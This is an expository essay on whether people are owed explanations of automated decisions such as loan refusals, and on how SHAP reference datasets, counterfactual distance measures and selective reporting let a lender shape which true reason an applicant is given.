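Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations because they need them to look after their own interests. The argument follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Justifying such a limit requires showing that it protects an important and widespread interest under threat, that nothing else protects that interest as well, and that everyone can tolerate the burdens it imposes.

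The interest in question is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, to plan how to meet their rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh's example of someone with none of these abilities is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court that has him killed. In a milder case, Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why.

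Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Courts and welfare offices qualify, as do lenders where people need credit to carry out their plans, but a film recommender probably doesn't.

People are owed explanations mainly of rules, reasons and causes, rather than of a model's calculations. To object to a rule or its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. The bank would have to explain why it counts years in the job and what tends to help borrowers repay.

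The cost condition is the hardest to meet. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be too complicated for non-experts, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people only a high-level account of the rules and free expert help in using it, similar to the help caseworkers and union representatives give. When an institution imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, it must not use a system so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules.

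This answer works only if a simple account of a complex model can be accurate enough. Vredenburgh regards the necessary techniques as available and inexpensive, but a simplified copy of a neural network may match its decisions for most applicants and not for the one asking for an explanation. The experts also need funding, and applicants may doubt their independence if the bank appoints and pays them.

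In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) focus instead on how decision-makers treat people. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in what they find out and how they act on it, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. If so, an applicant would seem to have a complaint even if they don't want to appeal.

### Arguments that there is no such right

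Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, whether of one decision or of a whole system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get the benefit people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

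The applicant with the wrong entry is a good test of this view. A right to see one's own records would let the applicant find the mistake without any explanation of the formula. But someone who doesn't know that years in the job matter has little reason to check that line in a long file. Much of the disagreement depends on how often this happens, which is a factual question about banks and their records.

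Taylor agrees that explanations would do good but doubts that this is enough to establish a right to them. With complex systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors made the difference to a decision. People often also want the reason behind a factor, and Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on someone. Finally, institutions would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor therefore suggests judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act against it, however it works internally.

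Outcomes are good evidence for complaints about the treatment of groups. But the applicant could not learn about the wrong entry from them, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well they can serve all the purposes of explanation. The point about reasons also applies better to the model than to the bank, which chose to count years in the job and can say why. Taylor replies that institutions often keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation could forbid that secrecy.

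Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise a different objection in *The Case Against Explainability*. They ask why the law makes judges and officials give reasons, and find that reasons improve decisions, support fair procedure, respect people as agents and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Reasons improve decisions because a judge who must defend a ruling in writing thinks harder beforehand, but requiring an explanation doesn't have this effect on a model. The paper concludes that explanations for end users do well only at strengthening authority, which is dangerous if the explanations can also manipulate people.

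Having to explain an AI system can still put pressure on the people who design and buy it. A bank that has to publish its formula has a reason to drop any criterion it would be embarrassed to defend.

### Whether a reliable system needs explaining

Some critics think a system needs a good track record rather than an explanation. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses several of their arguments, including Alex London's point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Buijsman replies by distinguishing a drug from the decision to prescribe it. Doctors who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why they chose it for a patient, and colleagues can criticise that choice.

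Durán and Jongsma worry that an explanation tool itself needs checking, and so does whatever people use to check it. Buijsman thinks this regress stops early because some tools give correct though incomplete information. For instance, someone with access to a bank's system can test the claim that the bank would have lent at an income of 50,000 simply by entering that income.

Robbins argues that anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. But people can often judge things without being able to explain how. For example, most passengers can tell whether someone drives well, but few could write down rules for driving.

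It is also hard to tell from a good record whether a particular decision is right. If 95% of a model's refusals are correct, 50 in every 1,000 are wrong, and the people wrongly refused can't use that figure to show it. Software that detects unusual cases can point to some likely errors, but Buijsman objects that it doesn't reveal whether the system handled an unusual case sensibly. Buijsman doesn't claim to have proved that explanations are necessary, and suspects that whether they help people notice more mistakes is partly an empirical question. The experiments on AI advice gave mixed results.

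### Who receives explanations in practice

In interviews that Bhatt and colleagues published in 2019, companies mostly used explanations internally, to help engineers debug their models. Dhar and colleagues argued in 2025 that access is still unequal, with developers and auditors typically able to study a model's internals while patients, applicants and defendants often receive "vague rationales or simplified narratives". They based this on publications from 2016 and 2018 rather than a new survey, so their paper is weak evidence of how common this was in 2025.

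It does illustrate how sensible choices can lead there. In its imagined hospital, a model predicts which heart patients are likely to return within 30 days. The clinician has to act quickly and the budget is small, so the designer produces explanations for the clinician but none for the patient, whom the prediction is about.

A more extreme, real case began in March 2025, when the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it found. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later only a criminal-records check. They did not show the students any evidence or tell the public how the tool influenced decisions. The case shows that a government can use AI in serious decisions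 and explain almost nothing to the people affected, though one contested policy can't establish what banks or hospitals do.

### When openness does harm

If the bank publishes its formula, some applicants will lie about how long they have been in their jobs, and the bank will have to spend money on checking. Others will actually stay in their jobs longer, which makes them better borrowers if steady work helps people repay. But if long tenure merely tends to accompany family wealth, staying longer raises their scores without changing the risk. Vredenburgh prefers explaining what causes repayment rather than which stand-ins the formula uses, and this would reduce this kind of gaming. But an applicant cannot use general advice about repaying loans to check a particular refusal.

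Weller warns that making all code and data public would remove the incentive to develop private systems. Bulgaria passed a law in 2016 that required much government software to be open source, and its supporters argued that taxpayers had paid for the software and should be able to see it. That argument does not apply to a private bank. Because a trained model depends on its data as well as its code, full disclosure could also expose the records of earlier borrowers.

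Information can also help people discriminate. Weller describes a simulation by Hammond and Axelrod in which agents could see which tribe others belonged to. Over many rounds, almost all agents came to cooperate only with their own tribe.

Openness may also fail to produce trust. Pamuk cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed in 2002 that public distrust had grown in the years when public administration pursued transparency most forcefully. The distrust may have had other causes, or officials may have deserved it. O'Neill was more broadly concerned that publishing more information does not stop institutions from deceiving people, and may encourage officials to write evasively.

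The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to non-experts may stop acting on reasons that only other experts would understand, or may invent simpler reasons and hide the real ones. An experienced loan officer might then turn down a promising small business because its promise is hard to put into words. But the duty to explain also restrains an officer whose "experience" is really prejudice, and outsiders cannot tell the two officers apart without hearing their reasons.

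In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) treats making algorithms explicable as a duty that a weightier one can override. For example, accuracy may matter more in medical diagnosis, and speed in an emergency. Cheon adds that the trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. Without that condition, a bank that benefits from secrecy could decide for itself how much secrecy is justified.

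### The hidden road

Faithful information can do harm even when nobody lies or cheats. Weller illustrates this with a version of Braess's paradox from the mathematician Frank Kelly. Six cars must travel from *s* to *t* through either *u* or *v*. The delay on each stretch depends on *x*, the number of cars using it.

| Stretch | Delay |
|---|---|
| *s* to *u*, and *v* to *t* | 10*x* |
| *s* to *v*, and *u* to *t* | *x* + 50 |
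| Hidden road from *u* to *v* | *x* + 10 |

While the road from *u* to *v* is unknown, three cars take each route and every driver has a delay of 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83. Once someone reveals the road, a driver on the route through *u* can take it as a shortcut to *v*, for a delay of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. This saves the driver 2, but it puts a fourth car on the stretch from *v* to *t*, which raises the delay for the three drivers on the other route to 93. One of them can then reduce their own delay to 92 by taking the shortcut too.

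Two cars then take each of the three routes. The delay is 10 × 4 + 2 + 50 = 92 on the original routes and 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 on the shortcut. No driver can do better by switching, so the delay for all six stays 9 higher than before.

In a variation, everyone knows about the road, but roadworks add 30 to its delay half of the time. Drivers who cannot find out whether there are roadworks avoid the road because its expected delay is *x* + 25, so their journeys take 83. If they can find out, their journeys take 83 when there are roadworks and 92 when there are none, an average of 87.5.

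The example proves that true information can leave everyone worse off, but whether it does depends on the traffic. With only two cars on the same roads, revealing the shortcut lowers the delay from 61 to 52. The harm arises because each driver slows down the others. An applicant who gets a wrong entry corrected doesn't harm other applicants in this way. But if many applicants learn how to raise their scores, the bank may raise its threshold, which hurts those who can't raise theirs. The paradox is therefore more relevant to publishing a formula than to explaining one refusal.

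### Who gains influence

Transparency gives influence to those who can use the information, and they are often not the people affected. Even useful advice can have drawbacks. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving home. Correct advice gives them a way to keep the child, but it also gives the agency power over their lives, since they can neither question the advice nor safely ignore it. The same is true of the bank, to a lesser degree. An applicant who learns that three years in the job would be enough may put up with a bad employer for two more.

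Detailed technical disclosure mainly helps experts. Governments often hire these experts from outside, sometimes from the firms that built the systems, and the experts can choose what to tell officials and the public. Pamuk illustrates the limits of openness with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the scores were racially biased. According to one study, the scores did contain racial disparities, which staff had reduced by distrusting the scores. Despite the county's openness, its officials never had to defend their aims in a public forum that reached the families most affected.

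In 2020 the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. An algorithm assigned grades instead, using each school's past results and the teachers' ranking of its students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The government's account of its aims was useful because it let the public connect a political choice with the students it harmed. Those aims were to limit grade inflation and keep overall results close to those of earlier years. Telling students what would have raised their grades would have been useless, because it was too late to change anything. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts, although by Pamuk's account the algorithm had broken no law.

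Pamuk concludes that officials should justify a system as a whole, including its purpose and who gains or loses by it. The students, however, received their grades together and could protest against a government that needed votes. People refused by a bank rarely know one another and cannot vote out its managers. A free adviser of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could collect their cases and look for a pattern. But the applicants would gain influence only if the bank had to respond to the adviser's findings, or if a regulator or court could make it respond.

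## How the choice of method settles what an explanation says

A bank that agrees to explain a refusal still has to decide how to produce the explanation. If its model is opaque, it needs a post-hoc method, and somebody at the bank or its software supplier has to choose the settings. Two honest analysts can therefore give different reasons for the same model's decision on the same applicant. A reader can see how this happens by working through the bank's simple formula by hand, which is income in thousands plus 10 times the years in the job.

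### Dividing a score among its inputs

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add to the team across all the orders in which the members could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on this idea, treating a model's inputs as the members and its output as the winnings.

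A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the method fills the gaps with values from other people's records. The calculation has two steps:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over all records z in D

φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- f is the model, and x is the record of the applicant whose score needs explaining.
- D is the reference dataset, and z is one record in it.
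- S is a group of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in it.
- f(x_S, z_rest) is the score of an invented person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and z's values for the rest.
- v(S) is the average score of these invented people.
- i is the input under study, n is the number of inputs, and S ∪ {i} is the group S with i added.
- φ_i is the attribution for input i. The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group.
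- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the reference dataset consists of all the bank's applicants, who on average earn 50,000 and have been in their jobs for two years. The applicant has an income of 30,000 and, according to the bank's records, one year in the job. With both inputs taken from the reference dataset, the average score is 50 + 20 = 70. With the applicant's own income it is 30 + 20 = 50, with their own years in the job it is 50 + 10 = 60, and with both it is 30 + 10 = 40. Adding income first lowers the score from 70 to 50, and adding it second lowers it from 60 to 40, so its attribution is −20. Adding years in the job lowers the score by 10 in either order, so its attribution is −10. The two attributions add up to −30, the difference between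 the applicant's score and the average score.

When a score is a weighted sum, as here, there is a shortcut:

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − m_i)

Here w_i is the input's weight, x_i is the applicant's value for that input and m_i is its average in the reference dataset. Income gets 1 × (30 − 50) = −20 and years in the job gets 10 × (1 − 2) = −10.

### One applicant, two main reasons

The bank could instead compare the applicant with people who have similar incomes and got the loan. Suppose they earn 32,000 on average and have been in their jobs for five years.

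| Reference dataset | Average score | Attribution of income | Attribution of years in the job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (50, two years) | 70 | −20 | −10 | Income |
| Approved applicants with similar incomes (32, five years) | 82 | −2 | −40 | Years in the job |

The main reason changes even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the applicant scored lower than applicants in general, while the second explains why the applicant scored lower than people with similar pay who got the loan.

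This matters a great deal to an applicant whose record wrongly lists one year in their current job instead of three. They would probably find the mistake if the bank's letter attributed the rejection to job tenure, but a letter citing income would give them no reason to check that entry.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, made a similar switch using real data from Lending Club, a US lending company. They explained why a model had put a high-income borrower's risk of default at 28%, too high for a loan. Against all applications, the attributions of credit score, income and debt burden each rounded to 0.00. Against accepted applications, they were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11 respectively. The switch could therefore have changed a letter listing several reasons, but not one giving only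 the main reason.

The effect depends on how different the reference datasets are. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's score against all applicants, against those who defaulted and against those who repaid. The results for all applicants and for those who repaid were fairly similar, because most people in the data had repaid. *RelShap* (2026) treats the difference between using a model's training data and using the full dataset as negligible when the two have the same distribution. The bank's two groups differ much more, because one has only successful applicants and the other includes everyone the bank refused.

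Averaging over a reference dataset can also hide an important input. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution. Yet in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases, it had the largest attribution. It pushed the prediction up in some comparisons and down in others, so these effects cancelled out in the average.

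### Inputs that tend to go together

Filling gaps from other people's records can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Another version of the method avoids this by using only records that match the applicant on the inputs already in S. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two versions for weighted sums. For these, the shortcut above works for the first version, but the second is much harder to calculate.

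The two versions can lead to very different conclusions about discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose hiring model accepts every man and rejects every woman, regardless of how well they lift. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. To explain why the model accepted a man who lifts well, the first version attributes 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting, while the second attributes 0.05 to each.

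The second result arises because every applicant who lifts well is a man, so anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can predict that the model will accept him, even though the model does not use lifting ability. A regulator who took the numbers as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it weighs strength as heavily as sex.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting feature attributions, warns that the two versions of the Shapley value can differ by any factor for some models with perfectly correlated inputs. Readers therefore can't tell what a reported Shapley value measures unless they know which version was used.

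### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, require every input outside the stated change to keep its value, and ideally the change is as small as possible. Finding such a counterfactual is an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≥ t

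Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model and t is the score needed for approval, which is 60 at the bank. The function dist measures how far apart the two records are, and somebody has to decide how. A simple choice is

dist(x, x′) = |change in income| / a + |change in years| / b

where the vertical bars mean the size of the change regardless of direction, and a and b are the amounts that count as one step.

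The applicant needs 20 more points, which could come from earning 20,000 more or staying in the job two more years. If the bank counts 20,000 of income or one year in the job as one step, the raise takes one step and the extra years take two, so the nearest counterfactual is an income of 50,000. If the bank instead counts 5,000 of income as a step, the same raise takes four steps, and the nearest counterfactual becomes three years in the job.

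The bank gets a third answer if it keeps the first step sizes but measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared steps. The nearest record then has an income of 46,000 and 1.4 years in the job, because 46 + 14 = 60. All three statements are true of the model, but they amount to different advice for the applicant. Only the one about three years in the job matches the applicant's real history and so would expose the mistake.

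Wachter and colleagues don't prescribe a distance measure, and they note that philosophers have long debated such measures without agreeing. They suggest considering what the person can change and giving several varied counterfactuals where one would be less useful. This is good advice for a bank that wants to help, but an examiner can't use it to determine which counterfactuals a less helpful bank should have given.

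### Four choices open to the provider

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices a provider can use to influence an explanation: the method, its parameters, the exact model, and the reference dataset for methods that use one. They illustrate these choices with small experiments, most of them on standard research datasets.

To compare methods, researchers trained one model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, and explained its prediction for one person in four ways. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a large attribution. DiCE, which starts from counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first.

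The parameters of a counterfactual search include the distance measure. Even one method can produce many answers. On the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual, but a refusal letter has room for only a few.

Models that perform about equally well can produce different explanations. On a dataset of diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their attributions differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical person from one model, which was right 76% of the time, still worked on another, which was right 74% of the time. An applicant could follow a bank's advice for a year and then be rejected because the bank had switched to a model that performed about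 as well.

The choice of reference dataset can change which input an explanation points to. In an invented population with two groups, which could be men and women, comparing a person with everyone instead of only with their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

These experiments show that large differences can occur, but they cover too few datasets and individual cases to show how often they occur in banks. The results naturally differ because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues' point is that the provider can decide what to measure, and an applicant who receives a single result doesn't know what the others would have been. Other researchers have shown that providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but these four choices give a provider a lot of freedom even without manipulation.

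### How practitioners handle disagreement

Most people who produce explanations don't want to deceive anyone, but they run into the same problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact numbers than about whether the methods agreed on the top inputs, their order and the direction of their effect. One remembered two explanations of a loan denial. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

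Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods. One test used a model that sorted criminal defendants into high and low risk from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more inputs to rank. On photographs, however, LIME, which imitates the model near one case with a simpler formula, ranked the parts of the picture almost identically to a version of SHAP.

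In a second study, 25 practitioners and academic researchers compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant and decided which they would rely on. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose the version of SHAP 67% of the time it was offered, and another method, Gradient × Input, only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition, and in about a quarter, they said SHAP and LIME suit data in tables.

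Choosing an explanation method by intuition is risky because explanations are most useful for finding faults when they are surprising. For example, someone who expects a model to be fair may discard the one explanation that points to race.

The paper's best-known result is that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules to settle disagreements between explanations or did not know how to settle them. This figure covers only the 14 people who said they met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using the method that was easiest to run. Five described no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it suggests that an applicant's explanation can depend on an analyst's habits.

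### Sets of equally good explanations

Research from 2026 has shifted from disagreement between methods to the many results that a single method can give. Calculating the exact Shapley value of one of n inputs requires 2^(n − 1) groups of the other inputs, which is more than 500,000 when n is 20. Software therefore usually uses a random sample of these groups, so the result can change from one run to the next.

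*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the top three reasons are the amount of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and the same data about her, the top three are her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

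Alice's case comes from German Credit and seems to be unusual. For the same type of model on that dataset, the leading reason stayed the same in about 96% of runs. On a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading reason differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. Each run used 100 reference records, a common number in practice. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which using 1,000 records made the results more stable but required more computation. The bank can therefore reduce much of this randomness by paying for more computing, but it must still choose whom to compare Alice with.

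Randomness also enters when developers train the model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines Rashomon sets, which here are sets of models that predict about equally well but come from different training runs. The models' attributions could differ noticeably, and the random numbers from which training starts tended to cause the most variation. These numbers are arbitrary, but they can affect the reasons a bank gives a customer.

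*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) extends the idea from models to explanations. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs, then trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores well. The table shows the size of the attributions, ignoring whether each input pushed the score up or down.

| Input | From the true formula | Range across the five models |
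|---|---|---|
| Credit inquiries | 37.5 | 35.6 to 41.8 |
| Length of credit history | 31.25 | 27.7 to 35.4 |
| Share of available credit in use | 25 | 22.6 to 24 |
| Missed payments | 24 | 22.1 to 25.4 |

Li concludes that the data alone cannot settle which explanation is right. But all five models have the same top two inputs in the same order. The only difference is that the last two inputs, which are almost tied, change places in two of the models. In this easy case, a customer who asked for the main reasons would have got the same answer whichever model was used.

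Li's solution is to collect a set of explanations and combine them. An explanation belongs to the set if it is close enough to the true one and helps a model predict almost as well as possible. This definition assumes that a true explanation exists, which Bordt and colleagues deny, but the two papers mean different things by "true explanation". Li wants to recover the relationship in the data that produces credit scores, while Bordt and colleagues ask why a model made one particular decision. Knowing what drives credit risk would not tell Alice why this bank's model turned her down.

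### Whether one explanation can be the true one

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to check competing explanations against. They compare the problem to clustering data, where several groupings can be reasonable and none is the correct one.

Any single counterfactual is either true or false of the model, but when several are true, the model doesn't determine which of them is *the* reason for the refusal.

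Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations are almost never unique. They find that the inventors of different methods disagree about what an explanation is. Some assume that an explanation exists in the model and can be read off, while others hold that a case can be explained only relative to a reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the choice of reference point as legitimate because changing the reference point changes the question being answered. On this view, analysts go wrong if they don't state their choice or present the result as the only one. The bank could meet this standard by writing that the applicant's income was low compared with the incomes of all applicants.

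Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a score satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the attributions add up to the full difference. But the proof applies only once somebody has decided how to fill in the missing inputs. Merrick and Taly found that several methods based on this kind of proof gave different results, even without sampling error.

Sanity checks do narrow the choice, as Bordt and colleagues accept. If a method's results stay the same when the model changes completely, they contain no information about the model. Another reasonable check requires an attribution of zero for any input the model ignores, which rules out the misleading version in the moving company example. But both of the bank's attributions pass these checks. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) reports a similar problem with models of physical processes. Two choices of reference value led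 to very different attributions, which scored nearly the same on a standard test of faithfulness.

An explanation is also not safe to trust just because several methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers train models so that explanation methods agree more, and treat the amount of disagreement as adjustable. If a bank did this, the agreement would partly reflect the bank's own decision.

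Fixed defaults are a stronger reply. A regulator could require every lender to use the same method, the same parameters and the same kind of reference dataset, such as all applicants from the previous year. Lenders could then not pick the settings that suited them, and applicants could compare letters from different lenders. Bordt and colleagues agree that good defaults are possible for some parameters. The lender would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to object to one of two equally accurate models. But a lender that chose its model for the explanations would have less freedom to choose it for profit.

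Defaults would limit what the bank can do, but they wouldn't make the resulting explanation the true one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Stable results wouldn't make the explanation the true one either. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that replaces the reference dataset with a small summary of it. The results hardly varied between runs, but on the larger credit dataset, the top three reasons usually differed substantially from those calculated with the full data.

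If the regulator chose "all applicants", an obvious default, the bank would blame the applicant's income and the wrong entry would go undiscovered. Even so, it is better for the regulator to choose than the bank, because a regulator sets the rule before any particular case arises and gains nothing when a refusal goes uncontested.

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the reference dataset. The applicant could then ask why the bank refused them but accepted others on similar pay, and would learn that the difference was years in the job. But few applicants know that an explanation depends on a comparison, so most wouldn't think to ask for a different one. A rule could instead require every letter to include two comparisons, one with all applicants and one with similar people who got the loan. At this bank, the two together would draw attention to both pay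 and years in the job. With 20 inputs, two comparisons might not draw attention to them all, which is one reason some researchers prefer readable models, and why Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to test a model's decisions directly.

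## How reporting only some reasons gives the explainer power

Even after a bank has settled its method and settings, it usually has more true statements to make than fit in a refusal letter. The applicant who scored 40, for example, would have reached the required 60 with 20,000 more in income or two more years in the job. The bank can truthfully report either and omit the other, and the applicant may plan the next year or two around the one it reports.

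### Why a usable explanation has to leave things out

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that highlight a few inputs and withhold the rest. These include counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that US credit law requires. A model may use so many inputs that a letter suggesting a change to each would overwhelm its reader, so even a lender with nothing to hide has to choose which ones to mention. A short explanation also lets lenders keep their models secret, however complex those models are.

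The reasons the bank leaves out may matter more than those it reports, as with the lender that concealed that it would have approved the same applicant if she had been a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) gives a similar pair of possible explanations for why Nora cannot get a mortgage: she would have got it with a higher income, or if she had not been Latina.

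An explainer who reports only what people can change can leave out a discriminatory reason and still seem considerate. De Vries, in *"What if…?"-explanations*, discusses an online marketplace that bans a seller as a suspected fraudster. The seller might have escaped the ban with fewer transactions, better reviews, a bank account in the EU or a different gender. The marketplace could leave out gender because the seller can't easily change it, but this may cover up discrimination. But reporting every counterfactual would confuse the seller or give away too much of the model.

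### Advice that works only inside the model

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 50,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a new job at that salary and reapplies, but the bank refuses again because changing jobs has reset their years in the job to zero.

| What the applicant does | Income (thousands) | Years in the job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a better-paid job | 50 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
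| Gets the same raise from the present employer | 50 | 1 | 60 | Approved |
| Waits a year and gets a smaller raise | 40 | 2 | 60 | Approved |
| Waits two years on the same pay | 30 | 3 | 60 | Approved |

The bank's statement was true, because a counterfactual keeps everything else constant. Barocas and colleagues use the same two inputs to show that people often can't change one thing at a time. Explanations like this one assume that a change in an input corresponds to an action a person can take. This applicant even gave up a job that would already have entitled them to the loan if their record had been correct.

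Barocas and colleagues find other hidden assumptions. The step sizes that decide which counterfactual is nearest usually come from how widely each input varies in the data, so they don't reflect how much money, time or effort a change would take for a particular person. Advice can also conflict with a person's other needs. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one to get a loan.

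The advice is also reliable only if the model stays the same and rewards every step in the recommended direction. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and a complex model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Wachter and colleagues want lenders to treat a counterfactual as a promise, even if the model has since changed. That would still not protect the applicant who changes jobs unless the bank also named the inputs that had to stay the same.

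In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that recommends a specific change and truthfully reports the result it would bring. Recipients can weigh that result against what the change would require of them, so they never end up worse off than if they had done nothing, provided that they either follow the recommendation exactly or change nothing. Simplified formulas that only approximate the model lack this guarantee, since they may exaggerate how much a change will help. Vo and colleagues think people will rarely try other changes where experimenting is costly, as it is in credit. But the applicant who changes jobs believes they are following the bank's advice, not experimenting.

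### Helpful advice requires intrusive knowledge

The bank could choose the more useful counterfactual only if it knew much more about the applicant than a loan application contains. Whether the applicant can look for a better-paid job may depend on their health, a new baby, an ageing relative or plans to return to education. The bank could find some of this on social media.

Explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives, but a lender can tailor one only by judging what is best for the recipient and invading their privacy, which is itself part of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. People who knew that lenders looked at their friendships might also start to change or hide them to get credit.

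Some people would accept the intrusion because they find a full model overwhelming and may prefer tailored advice, just as clients tell lawyers their secrets and leave important decisions to them. Barocas and colleagues take this seriously, but point out that lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders do not. A bank could use the knowledge that would improve its advice to work out which advice was most profitable.

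### The lender chooses what to aim for

Most work on counterfactuals treats a loan decision as a yes or a no, although lenders also set the interest rate. Suppose the bank charges 12% to people who score at least 60 and 7% to people who score at least 80. An income of 50,000 would have been enough only for the 12% loan. The 7% loan would have required 70,000 with one year in the job, or 50,000 with three. If the letter mentions neither the rate nor the cheaper loan, the applicant may conclude that 12% is the normal price of credit. On a loan of 10,000, the higher rate adds about 500 in interest in the first year.

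Getting a cheap loan may also require a different change from getting an expensive one. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who learns that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that this loan is expensive and that she would have to reduce her debt to get a cheaper one.

Barocas and colleagues describe how a lender could let applicants choose which interest rate to aim for, pick the rate it thinks is right for them, or pick the rate that earns it the most. Explanations are meant to return some power to the people a decision affects, but the lender gains a new power by deciding what to disclose. Barocas and colleagues show that the explanation itself would not reveal abuse of this power, though they do not measure how often lenders abuse it.

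### Advice in place of understanding

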